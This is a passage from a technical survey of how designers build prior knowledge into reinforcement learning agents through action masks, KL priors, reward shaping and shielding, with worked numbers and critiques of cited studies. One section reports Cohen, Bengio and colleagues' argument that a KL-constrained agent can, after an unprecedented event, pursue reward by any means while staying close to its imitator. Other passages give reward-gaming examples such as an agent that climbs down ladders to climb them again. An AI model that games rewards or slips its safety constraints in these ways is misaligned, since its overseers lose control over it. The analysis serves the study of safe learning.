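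Their theorem makes this precise for a network whose logits are linear in a set of features. The logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w_a is the action's list of weights. Let s* be a state the agent has not visited and a an action that is valid there but invalid in every state visited so far. All n actions start out equally likely. The theorem has two conditions:

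- *Dominance gap*: in every visited state, a is worth less than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- *Feature alignment*: φ(s*)·E[c(s)φ(s)] is positive. The average runs over visited states, and c(s) is π(a|s) times the size of the action's advantage, meaning its value minus the policy's average value in that state.

Each update then lowers the logit of a at s* by κ, which is the learning rate times the quantity in the alignment condition. If K_T is the sum of these reductions over T updates,

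π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n.

In the proof, the updates to the logits in a state sum to zero, so if one logit has fallen by K_T, the others have together risen by K_T. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum of the exponentials is at least n, its starting value. Dividing e^(−K_T) by this sum gives the bound. In Craftax, with 43 actions, a K_T of 5.5 is enough to lower the probability of descending from 0.023 to below 0.0001.

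Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as growing exponentially with training steps, which is more than the bound implies. The bound falls exponentially in K_T, but K_T can grow slowly because κ is proportional to the probability of a in the visited states, which is also falling. If s* has exactly the same features as the visited states, K_T grows only as the logarithm of T, and the bound falls roughly as 1/T.

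In theory, rewarding entropy limits the suppression. In this report's notation, where the entropy bonus has weight 1/β, the theorem gives a floor of exp(−β·r_max/(1−γ)), where r_max is the largest reward. With β = 1, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the floor is 0.000045. Huang and Ontañón used an entropy weight of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which would give a floor of e^(−10,000) for the same r_max. A much larger weight would raise the floor but also keep the agent trying useless actions everywhere. The proof also has a gap, because it counts an entropy bonus at s* that the agent doesn't earn before its first visit. Until then, any protection would have to come through the shared parameters.

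The experiments fit the mechanism well. Without masks, the probability of descending at a ladder fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. In MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks, unmasked agents' probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept both probabilities at about 0.5 or higher.

But the unmasked agents recovered. After a billion steps of Craftax, the largest network Zabounidis and colleagues tested had an average return of 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, 19.2 to 18.9, and in MiniHack both reached the maximum of 1. In these games, training without a mask slowed learning more than it reduced final performance. The µRTS agents trained for a two-thousandth as many steps as the Craftax agents, which may be part of why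 they never recovered.

### Running a masked agent without its mask

Action masking requires correct information about which actions are valid. A simulator can provide this during training, but a robot in a building may not have it. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks from their trained Craftax agent, its return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The network's features were similar for states where an action was valid and states where it was not, with a correlation of about 0.8 or more, because the network had not needed to learn the difference while the mask ruled out invalid actions.

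To fix this, they train the network to predict which actions are valid, with the true masks as labels. Mistakes count for more when they would change the policy more, as measured by the KL divergence between the policies under the true and predicted masks. (They set masked logits to −20 instead of minus infinity here to keep the divergence finite.) This training lowered the correlation to about 0.4. With predicted masks, the agent then scored 43.2, compared with 21.2 under a standard weighting of the mistakes.

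Zabounidis and colleagues compare the 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent trained without masks, and report a drop of 2 per cent. But the agent with the predictor scored 48.8 when it had true masks, so relying on its own predictions lowered its score by 5.6 points, although the predictor was about 99 per cent accurate. A designer who knew that true masks would be missing after training would have got a slightly higher final score here by never using them. The predictor does make training steadier, and it provides an explicit model of validity that people can inspect and correct.

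### Continuous actions

The thrust of a drone's rotor can take any value in a range, so the designer has no list of logits to edit and must instead describe a region of permitted actions. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) devised three ways to confine an agent to such a region, provided the region is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

The *distributional mask*, the direct counterpart of a discrete mask, sets the probability density outside the permitted region to zero and rescales the rest. The *ray mask* shrinks the action space into the region by moving each action towards the region's centre. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the permitted ones from 0 to 0.5, an action of 1 becomes 0.5 and an action of 0.5 becomes 0.33. With the *generator mask*, the agent chooses weights for a fixed number of vectors, whose weighted sum always lies in the region.

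The ray mask leaves the policy gradient unchanged. The distributional mask adds a term for the rescaling, which depends on how much of the policy's probability lies inside the region. This term was too hard to compute, so Stolz and colleagues treated the rescaling factor as a constant. The agent then samples from the masked policy but learns from the unmasked one, which amounts to naive masking. A follow-up paper, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025), reports that this shortcut severely degrades performance. Stolz and colleagues instead approximate the region with boxes, for which the term has an exact formula, and report significant improvements on three test problems. Several boxes can also cover a region made of separate pieces, which the earlier methods could not handle.

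The 2024 tests covered four control problems, with ten training runs each. On a task of reaching a goal around an obstacle, the average return was −71 without a mask and between −20 and 19 with one. Masked agents also did better than the unmasked agent on two drone-balancing tasks. Replacing each forbidden action with a random permitted one worked about as well on those two tasks, so the gain there came from restricting the actions rather than from how the masks restricted them.

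The widest gap was on a walking robot with a power limit, where the ray mask scored 1,942 and the unmasked agent scored 1. But the episode ended whenever the robot exceeded the limit, and more than 92 per cent of possible actions exceeded it. An agent that was free to exceed the limit did slightly better than the ray mask, but it broke the limit almost constantly. Stolz and colleagues left the distributional mask out of this test because it took about 170 times as long to compute as ordinary training.

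All three masks rely on the designer being able to draw the boundary exactly. *CAMEL* (2025) drops this assumption. It takes bounds on the action from a language model's suggestion and applies them only part of the time, so the agent also learns outside them.

### Masks the agent has to learn

If nobody can write the mask down in advance, the agent can learn it by trying actions. Reboul and colleagues studied how much performance the agent must lose while learning this way. In their model, each state-action pair has d known features, and their weighted sum gives a score. The action is valid if the score is positive. The agent doesn't know the weights, but every attempt reveals the exact score. An invalid attempt forfeits the rest of the episode.

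Each attempt from which the agent learns something new determines one more of the d unknown weights, or a combination of them. An agent that never repeats a known mistake therefore makes at most d mistakes. If an episode has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the total loss is at most H·d, however long the agent continues. Reboul and colleagues prove that every algorithm loses at least about a quarter of that in the worst case.

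Their algorithm for reaching this limit assumes that every untested action is valid until proven otherwise. This can lose more reward than necessary. Suppose one of many doors leads to a reward of H and the rest end the episode, except for a few that lead down a corridor worth H − 1. At the end of the corridor, the agent can test the doors while losing almost no reward. The optimistic algorithm never goes there because it always assumes that the next untested door is worth H. A second algorithm, λ-planning, assigns a value to information and looks for the place where obtaining it loses the least reward. On 1,000 random problems with ten states and five actions, the two performed similarly when they started from nothing. When they started from a mask known to resemble the right one, λ-planning lost less reward in all but the smallest problems.

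The bound depends heavily on the exact scores. A game usually reports only whether a move is legal, not how far an illegal move was from being legal.

Sometimes the designer knows the rules but the agent can't see the facts they refer to. In Sudoku, a number may not appear twice in a row or column, but an agent that receives a picture of the board first has to read the digits. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) let the agent learn to read and play at the same time. A neural network estimates which facts hold, such as "the top left cell contains a 1". A logical circuit built from the rules gives zero probability to contradictory combinations of facts. The program takes the most probable combination, checks each action's precondition against it, and masks the actions that fail. The only feedback on the reading is whether a move broke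 the rules.

On 5×5 Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits, Han and colleagues' method had violations in 2.5 per cent of training episodes, compared with 53.7 per cent for the best competing method. With plain number inputs, it had violations in 4.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary policy-gradient agent. Learning became unstable when they replaced the circuit with a plain neural network, so the gain seems to come from the circuit's logic.

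They also trained agents on a single illegal move. An agent that learned from penalties lowered the probability of that one move, while their agent lowered the probabilities of four moves that broke the same rule. These results depend on the designer stating the rules correctly. The circuit can also grow exponentially with the number of facts and rules.

### Masks stated in words

A language model that plays chess writes its move as text, so a programmer would have to mask fragments of words instead of moves. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the mask in the prompt, as a list of allowed moves. If the model answers with anything else, it receives a fixed penalty and the attempt ends. This is a soft constraint because the model can still break the rule, and it becomes a hard mask only as the penalty approaches infinity.

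They also use the list of legal moves to make the model try different moves. Their training method samples a group of answers to the same position and learns from the differences in reward, so it learns nothing if the model gives the same move every time. After each group, the program therefore removes the moves already tried from the list and asks the model again. It stops when the model finds the move that a chess engine rates best, or after a set number of rounds. The masked moves are legal and may be good, and they return to the list the next time training visits the position.

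Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5 on 100,000 positions and tested them on 10,000 new puzzles. The smaller model trained with the shrinking list solved more puzzles than the larger one trained without it. In a separate comparison, models trained on positions from games against an engine also made smaller errors in full games when trained with the shrinking list. The models trained without the list saw the legal moves too, so the improvement came from forcing exploration rather than from telling the models the rules.

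## Discouraging and forbidding compared

A designer can build soft knowledge into Q-learning through the initial values, exploration or rewards, so Fox and colleagues were wrong to claim that Q-learning cannot use it. These methods differ from a prior policy, and from each other, in how long the preference lasts and whether it can change the agent's final policy.

### Where a preference can enter

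| Where the preference enters | Can learning cancel it? | Can it change the optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, as a KL penalty | Only if the action is better by a large enough margin, or as β rises | Yes, at any finite β |
| Logits, as a soft mask | Yes, by raising the action's own score | No |
| Exploration | No, but it affects only what the agent tries | No, if the agent keeps trying every action |
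| Initial values | Yes, once the agent has tried the action often enough | No, on the same condition |
| Potential-based reward shaping | Yes, as with initial values | No |
| Hard mask | No | Yes, if it forbids an action the task needs |

Suppose the designer of the four-move cell starts a Q-learning agent with a value of −5 for north, into the wall, and 0 for the other moves. The agent avoids north at first, but each time it tries that move, the update brings the estimate closer to its true value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original −5 has lost 90 per cent of its weight after 22 tries. Unlike a prior under a single rising β, the preference therefore fades separately for each action as the agent gathers evidence about it.

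The drawback is that the agent has to try the action. When a cart blocks the way east, north is worth −2.71 and south −3.44. An agent that always takes the move with the highest estimate will never learn that waiting at the wall is better, because the estimate for south never falls to −5. It needs some random exploration to correct the mistake.

The designer can instead put the preference into the agent's exploration. Suppose the agent makes a random move on 10 per cent of steps. While another move has a higher estimated value than north, the agent tries north on 2.5 per cent of steps if it draws its random moves uniformly, and on 0.2 per cent if it draws them from the soft prior. Q-learning converges to the same values either way, but it learns about north more slowly with the soft prior.

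The claim is closer to true in Fox and colleagues' own gridworlds. They set the learning rate to n^(−0.8), where n counts the visits to a state and action. The rate is 1 on the first visit, so the first sample replaces whatever initial value the designer chose.

A designer can even give a Q-learning agent a lasting preference by deducting a fixed amount from the reward for going north. Like the log-prior reward, this can make a worse move look best. Q-learning's update rule has no place for a prior, whereas G-learning lets the designer state a preference as a probability and control how quickly it fades. This is convenient, but it is a smaller advantage than the one Fox and colleagues describe.

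Policy-gradient agents have no table of action values to fill in, so their designers can use a soft mask instead. When all four scores start at 0, subtracting 2.79 from the score for north gives the soft prior's probabilities of 0.02 for north and 0.327 for each other action. But the objective doesn't penalize moving away from these probabilities. If north is better, training can cancel the mask by raising north's raw score by 2.79. Under a KL penalty, north would still have to be better by the break-even advantage of 2.79/β.

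Training can take a long time to cancel a soft mask, because the average update to an action's score equals the action's probability times its advantage over the policy's average. For the same advantage, an action with a probability of 0.02 gets about a twelfth of the update it would get at 0.25.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change the task. Suppose the designer of the cell adds a reward of 3 for every step towards the goal. Walking straight to the goal then earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. Shuttling forever between the cell and the square to its east earns 2 on the way out and −1 on the way back, for a discounted total of 5.79, so the agent earns more by never reaching the goal.

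Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the extra reward for a move from s to s′ comes from the numbers Φ, called potentials, that the designer has assigned to the two states:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted sum of the extra rewards is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is zero at the end, the sum is −Φ(s_0), which doesn't depend on what the agent did. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other form of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

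Potentials equal to the true state values work especially well. In the cell, these are −1.9 for the agent's own square, −1 for the square to the east and −2.71 for those to the south and west. The shaped reward is then 0 for moving east, −0.81 for north and −1.54 for south or west, so the agent can rank the moves correctly after trying each one once.

In tabular Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial values. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every action value in state s. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. The proof is by induction and relies on Φ(s′) being the same for every action in the next state, so that it comes out of the maximum in the second agent's target, where it matches the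 first agent's shaping reward. The two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so agents that choose by the differences between action values, as most do, behave identically.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. They are easy to meet when the agents use a table, because both agents choose actions in the same way and so see the same kinds of experience. They are harder to meet with a neural network, because changing its initial output in one state also affects how it learns in others.

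The equivalence also means shaping can be as harmful as bad initial values. Wiewiora notes that values set too low can make the time to find a goal exponential in the size of the problem, while optimistic values keep it polynomial in deterministic tasks. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even perfect potentials need suitable starting estimates. In the cell, the shaped value of east is 0, so if every estimate starts at 0, trying east leaves its estimate unchanged and the agent still has to rule out the other moves. If the estimates start slightly below 0, the first try raises east's estimate above the others.

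This kind of shaping is poorly suited to expressing "walking into the wall is usually harmful", because the potential is assigned to a state and adds the same amount to all four moves in the cell. A designer who knows about actions has to translate that knowledge into a judgement about which states are promising.

### Keys, doors and faulty knowledge

Syed compared masks and shaping directly while varying the quality of the knowledge behind them. In the main task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small gridworld. It sees only the squares near it and receives a reward only at the end. The designer's knowledge is a knowledge graph, a list of relations between things. Three relations are critical: the agent can pick up a key, a key opens a door, and a door blocks the way to the goal. Syed kept zero to three of these and left the rest of the graph unchanged. In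 the corrupted version, each critical relation has a random wrong ending, such as "key opens green".

The mask applies to two actions, picking up and toggling (which opens doors). For example, it disables picking up if the graph lists some objects that the agent can pick up but the object in front of the agent is not one of them. The hard mask forbids the action, while the soft mask subtracts a penalty from its logit.

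The solve rates below come from ten runs of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, with 120,000 steps each. The two middle columns come from separate trials with random moves. An essential action is either picking up the key when facing it or toggling the door when facing it and holding the key.

| Critical relations | Actions masked | Essential actions blocked | Solve rate, hard mask | Solve rate, soft mask |
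|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, correct | 26.2% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2, correct | 21.9% | 28.6% | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 1, correct | 17.8% | 53.3% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 14.3% | 81.6% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 3, corrupted | 13.4% | 81.6% | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The worse graphs mask fewer actions but do more harm. With the complete graph, the agent spends most of its time facing something that is neither a key nor a door, and the mask removes both interactions without doing harm. With a graph that has no critical relations, the mask disables about one of the gridworld's seven actions, which would fit a mask that always disables one interaction and never the other. The agent needs both interactions at some point, so the number of masked actions is a poor measure of the harm.

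The rule goes wrong because it treats missing information as a prohibition. If the graph contains no information about keys, the designer has no grounds for forbidding the agent to pick one up. This mask therefore encodes more than the designer knows, contrary to the advice to encode all prior knowledge "but nothing more". Syed acknowledges that other masking rules may be less brittle.

The soft mask did better than the hard one whenever the knowledge was incomplete, but it could still do worse than using no graph. In a separate batch of runs, agents without any graph solved the task 21 times out of 30. The soft mask roughly matched that rate with two critical relations and fell far below it with fewer. This is probably because the reward comes only after the whole chain of actions. If a penalty makes picking up and toggling each ten times less likely, an untrained agent does both about a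 hundred times less often, and until it succeeds it has no evidence that the mask is wrong.

This soft mask is a logit penalty, so the results do not directly measure how a KL prior would perform. Training can remove the logit penalty completely, whereas a KL prior would continue to penalize the essential actions. Syed also reports only one penalty size, so the results do not show how performance changes between mild discouragement and prohibition.

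Shaping looked safer. The potential gave credit for carrying the key, seeing an open door and seeing the goal, each only if the graph contained the matching relation. The area under the learning curve, Syed's measure of learning speed, was 0.66 with three correct relations, 0.42 with three corrupted ones and 0.39 without a graph. Syed attributes the lack of harm to the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy. A simpler explanation is that the program gives no credit for a wrong relation, so corruption mostly turns the shaping off. A misleading potential, such as one that rewards walking away from the key, would have been a harder test. Under the theorem, the best policy would stay the same, but the agent may not find it in 120,000 steps.

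The same shaping rewards also hurt tabular Q-learning, lowering its area under the curve from 0.26 to 0.13. Its solve rate was only 0.03. Masking with the correct graph raised the area to 0.38. Syed attributes the harm to the size and frequency of the shaping rewards compared with the single reward for finishing. PPO averages over batches and rescales its updates, while in tabular Q-learning every fluctuation changes the table.

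The end of the episode may add to the problem. The potential drops to zero there, from at least 1 for an agent that holds the key and sees the goal. The environment's reward for success is at most 1, so the final step initially appears to bring a net reward of zero or less. In Wiewiora's terms, the table's initial values near the goal are too high, and the agent has to unlearn them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the solve rate was still zero when the shaping rewards were cut to a fifth, even though finishing then clearly brought a net gain and the area under the curve recovered to the level without shaping.

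Three of the five other gridworlds involved keys or doors, and the correct mask was the best method on all three. In the harder of the two rooms with a key and a door, for example, the area under the curve was 0.37 with the mask, 0.18 with shaping and 0.01 without a graph. Hard masks therefore gave both the largest gains and the worst failures in Syed's experiments.

### Rules of thumb as masks

Business rules usually have exceptions, and Stappert and colleagues tested what happens when designers enforce them anyway. They used PPO on three problems.

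The first is a car factory's paint shop. Cars arrive in random order, and the agent stores them in parallel lanes and retrieves them so that the painters change colour as rarely as possible. One mask removes impossible moves. Two more enforce moves that Stappert and colleagues describe as provably optimal, such as retrieving a car that matches the current colour. The last enforces a rule of thumb, which is to store a car behind one of the same colour.

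With eight lanes of eight cars, the agent with all four masks needed about half as many colour changes as the agent with none. With two lanes of two cars, the masks made almost no difference. With a medium-sized buffer, the final reward was higher with each added mask. The unmasked agent, which received a penalty of 10 for each impossible move, took 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward. Much of the knowledge in these masks was certain, so the result is weaker evidence about fallible rules.

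In the second problem, a company can switch off its air conditioning for up to three 15-minute periods a day to keep its electricity use below a limit of 1.24. The agent learns only at the end of the day whether it succeeded. The mask allows switching off only when the forecast for the next period exceeds a threshold. Without a mask, or with a threshold of 0.6 or lower, the agent never succeeded in 100 test days. With a threshold of 1.2, it succeeded on every test day with perfect forecasts and on 34 per cent of days with the noisiest ones.

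An untrained agent that switches off half the time uses up its three chances in an hour and a half on average. It then fails every day and has no success to learn from. A mask solves this, but a threshold of 1.2 is so close to the limit that the mask may be responsible for most of the agent's success. Stappert and colleagues do not compare the agent with a program that switches off whenever the mask permits.

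In the third problem, the agent manages inventory by deciding how much stock to order. A standard rule is to order enough to bring stock and outstanding orders up to a fixed level. One mask permits orders within 10 units of the rule's order, and the other permits any order at least as large as the rule's. The table gives the average cost per period, so lower is better. Holding an unsold item costs 1 per period.

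| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Close to the rule | At least the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The masks reduce costs by 2 to 5 per cent when lost sales are expensive, but increase them by up to 16 per cent when lost sales are cheap. The rule becomes optimal only as lost sales become infinitely expensive. If losing a sale costs no more than storing an item for one period, ordering less than the rule's quantity is probably cheaper, but the second mask forbids it. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

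Fox and colleagues recommend a soft prior for fallible preferences like these masks. Stappert and colleagues did not test a soft prior, although they call for comparisons between masking and reward shaping. They prefer masks partly for reasons unrelated to learning speed. Managers may trust a system more if they can forbid particular decisions, and they can add a mask to a trained policy without retraining it.

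### When the action does harm

In the cases so far, a wrong choice has only reduced reward or wasted time. But some actions injure people or destroy equipment, and a designer may care less about average reward than about whether such an action ever happens.

A soft prior discourages a damaging action, but enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the action has a prior probability of one in a million and brings 1 more reward than the alternative because the reward function leaves out the damage. The agent takes it with probability 0.00015 at β = 5, 0.02 at β = 10 and 0.998 at β = 20. In one of the noisy gridworlds of Fox and colleagues, β reached 25. A schedule for β that suits noisy value estimates would therefore remove the prior's protection.

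If the reward includes the damage, so that the action is worse overall than the alternative, a higher β makes the agent avoid the action more. The prior then matters mainly early in training, before the agent has learned how bad the action is. Even then, a low prior probability doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the action, since an agent that follows the prior has a 63 per cent chance of taking a one-in-a-million action at least once in a million steps.

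Limiting the total KL divergence is stricter than penalizing it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write that such a limit keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. How unlikely they stay depends on the limit. A total divergence of 1 can raise the probability of an outcome from one in a million to almost one in ten.

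The main concern is a reference policy that imitates people whose behaviour the designer trusts. Suppose these people would never press a certain button, but uncertainty about their behaviour leads the imitation to give pressing it a probability of 0.001. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator in new situations. The imitator must give some weight to the hypothesis that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then pursue reward by any means. If a short computer program can describe the event and the goal, this weight is not very small. After the event, the agent can obtain nearly the maximum reward while diverging only modestly from the imitator, however carefully people behaved before. More training data helps only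 by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence of a milder form of the same weakness. They propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they do not yet have a practical way to build one.

### Shielding

*Shielding* forbids unsafe actions rather than penalizing them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) require the designer to supply a safety specification, written in a formal language for stating what must always hold, and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. A program then treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the most dangerous move the model allows. It finds all the situations from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield blocks any action that could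 lead out of them.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. If nobody draws water, opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. A mask that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could be closed.

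Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification, during training or afterwards, as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, a violation could follow whatever the agent did next. Learning guarantees carry over because the task without the blocked actions is still an ordinary decision problem. If the agent can observe the shield's internal state, it converges to the best policy the shield permits.

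In tests that included two gridworlds, a simulated car and the water tank, shielded agents committed no violations and mostly learned faster. In one gridworld, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions failed to reach the maximum reward, much as large penalties had stopped exploration in the µRTS games. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. But the gridworld shields used exact models of the environment, which designers rarely have.

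The guarantee covers only harms described in the specification, and it holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. If the tank springs a leak that the abstraction rules out, the situation counts as a win for the agent in the game, and the shield may allow anything from then on. The shield also has to stay on after training. In one version, it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones and gives the agent the reward for the replacement, so the agent never learns to avoid unsafe choices on its own.

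*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement for a known model. The method estimates from samples how likely each action is to lead to each state, and puts a confidence interval around every estimate. The shield assumes the worst probabilities inside those intervals and permits a set amount of risk. If the remaining risk allowance is 1 per cent and an action could cause a violation 2 per cent of the time, the shield lets the agent choose that action with a probability of at most one half, provided the alternative is safe. This limit stays the same however much reward the action offers, whereas under a soft prior the agent would choose the action more often as its reward increased.

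The guarantee now holds with a chosen confidence, which was 95 per cent in the experiments. Shields built from single best estimates often missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, although each test used only 15 episodes and three training runs, too few to check a small risk precisely. With little data, the robust shields lowered the reward, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build a shield.

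Samples alone cannot show that something never happens. If an action has not caused an accident in 1,000 tries, the kind of 95 per cent interval Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use still allows an accident rate of almost 0.4 per cent. They therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any possible transition can have. Their samples also come from a simulator, where accidents do no harm. The mask-learning agents of Reboul and colleagues need less advance knowledge, but they learn by committing violations, which is unacceptable if a single violation would be a disaster. Alshiekh and colleagues consider it unavoidable to have some approximate model of which actions are unsafe, because without one nobody can tell which actions to block.

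## How an incorrect prior policy hinders learning

Fox and colleagues warn that an incorrect prior can hinder learning, but they do not explain how. In the earlier example, north is worth 1 and the other moves 0, but the soft prior gives north a probability of 0.02. The agent will try north later than it should. If β stops rising, the agent will keep choosing worse moves some of the time. It will also underestimate every route that passes through the cell.

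### Late first trials

An agent that draws its moves from the soft prior needs 50 visits on average to try north once, compared with 4 under a uniform prior. It needs 149 visits to have a 95 per cent chance of trying north at least once, compared with 11. If a route requires three such moves in a row, the agent completes it on average once in 125,000 attempts, compared with once in 64.

This delay occurs when the agent explores with the prior or with its own learned policy, as policy-gradient agents usually do. The penalty itself doesn't cause it. In the gridworld experiments of Fox and colleagues, the agent chose every action uniformly at random, so a bad prior could not have delayed the trial of any action.

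Raising β can lengthen the delay. Suppose the agent explores with its learned policy, its untested estimate for north is 1 below its estimates for the other moves, and β rises by 0.01 on every visit. The probability of choosing north then falls from 0.02 towards zero before the agent has any evidence about that move. The agent has a 13 per cent chance of never trying north, whereas under a uniform prior that chance is negligible. The convergence proof for G-learning does not cover this agent, because the agent may stop trying north.

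One way to get an agent to try an action sooner is to overestimate the rewards of actions it has seldom tried. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm of this kind for problems with a single state and rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward, then applies the usual formula for the policy. The bonus shrinks as the action is tried more often. It can multiply the odds of an untried action by at most e^β, or 148 at β = 5. That is enough to make an action with a prior probability of 0.02 likely, but an action with a prior probability of one in a million would remain very unlikely.

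### A biased policy and distorted values

If β stays at 2, the agent goes north only 13 per cent of the time, however much data it collects. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that when the penalty is strong enough, the reference policy may already be good enough under the penalised objective, leaving the agent nothing to learn.

A bad reference policy can do harm even when an algorithm is guaranteed to learn fast. Ji and colleagues bound the agent's total shortfall over time, and their bounds do not depend on the reference policy. However, they measure the shortfall against the best policy for the penalised objective, and a bad reference policy makes that policy worse. As they point out, an algorithm that does well on this measure may not do well on ordinary reward.

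Third, an incorrect prior in one state can also harm the agent's choices in states where the prior is correct. Suppose the agent stands at a fork next to the cell. One way leads into the cell, where it can get a reward of 1, and the other ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, entering the cell is the better choice because it is worth 0.9. At β = 5, however, the soft prior lowers the cell's soft value to 0.27, so entering it appears to be worth only 0.25. The agent then enters the cell 22 per cent of the time, even with a uniform prior at the fork. If the prior in the cell were uniform too, it would enter 68 per cent of the time. The agent therefore visits the cell less often and has fewer chances to learn that north is good there.

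At β = 10, moving into the cell has a value of 0.55, and the agent prefers it again. The bias in the policy and the distortion in the values both disappear as β goes to infinity, provided that the prior gives the best action a probability above zero, the agent keeps trying every action, and β rises slowly enough for the value estimates to adjust.

Advice can also make an agent overestimate the value of an action. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) advised an agent in a simplified version of the video game Kangaroo to go up whenever it was on a ladder. Their program applied the advice by raising the estimated value of going up above that of every other action. The agent learned to climb down ladders so that it could climb up them again. A KL penalty would not create this incentive, since an agent that follows the prior incurs no penalty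 but gets no extra reward. The evidence for the loop is mostly descriptive. They measured policy quality as the share of three rules that the learned policy satisfied. Agents scored 100 per cent with or without the advice, and the score fell to 67 per cent only for agents given both the advice and reward shaping.

### False certainty away from the data

A rough guess at a probability may be good enough for a prior over a short list of actions. Priors for continuous actions are usually Gaussian, and they are much less forgiving. If the prior has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the agent's policy has mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is

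KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

Suppose the agent's policy has a variance of 0.01 and its mean is 0.3 away from the prior's. The divergence is 1.15 if the prior's variance is 0.09, 4.5 if it is 0.01 and 48 if it is 0.001.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, showed how this can destabilise training. Their agents improve a policy by following the slope of the objective with respect to the action. The prior contributes the slope of its log density,

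−(a − μ₀)/σ₀²,

weighted by 1/β. For an action 0.3 from the prior's mean, the size of this slope is 3.3, 30 or 300 for the three variances above. At a fixed distance it grows as one over the variance, so a prior that is certain enough overwhelms anything the agent has learned about reward.

Priors fitted to demonstrations easily become this certain. The usual method trains a neural network to predict a mean and a variance for the action in each state, choosing the parameters that make the demonstrated actions most probable. This procedure doesn't train the network to be uncertain in states that the demonstrator never visited. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variance was small near the demonstrations and even smaller, almost zero, away from them.

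Rudner and colleagues tested how a prior's certainty affects learning by changing only its variance. The prior's mean action achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance. They tried variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. As the variance fell, the gradients and the penalties for departing from the mean action grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns fell or improved more slowly. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

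Their remedy is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the action in a new state from demonstrated states that resemble it. The designer chooses the kernel, a function that measures this resemblance. With one noiseless demonstration and a common kernel, scaled so that the predicted action has a variance of 1 without data, the variance at distance d from the demonstrated state is 1 − exp(−d²). That is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1 and almost 1 at 3. The agent therefore stays close to the demonstrator's actions in familiar states and explores in unfamiliar ones.

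With this prior, the agent learned to open the door 90 per cent of the time within 100,000 steps. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed about four times as many steps. The new method also beat all its competitors on three locomotion tasks. On one of them, HalfCheetah, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15. However, the new method takes more computing time, since a pass of training with 15,000 data points took 47 seconds instead of 12.

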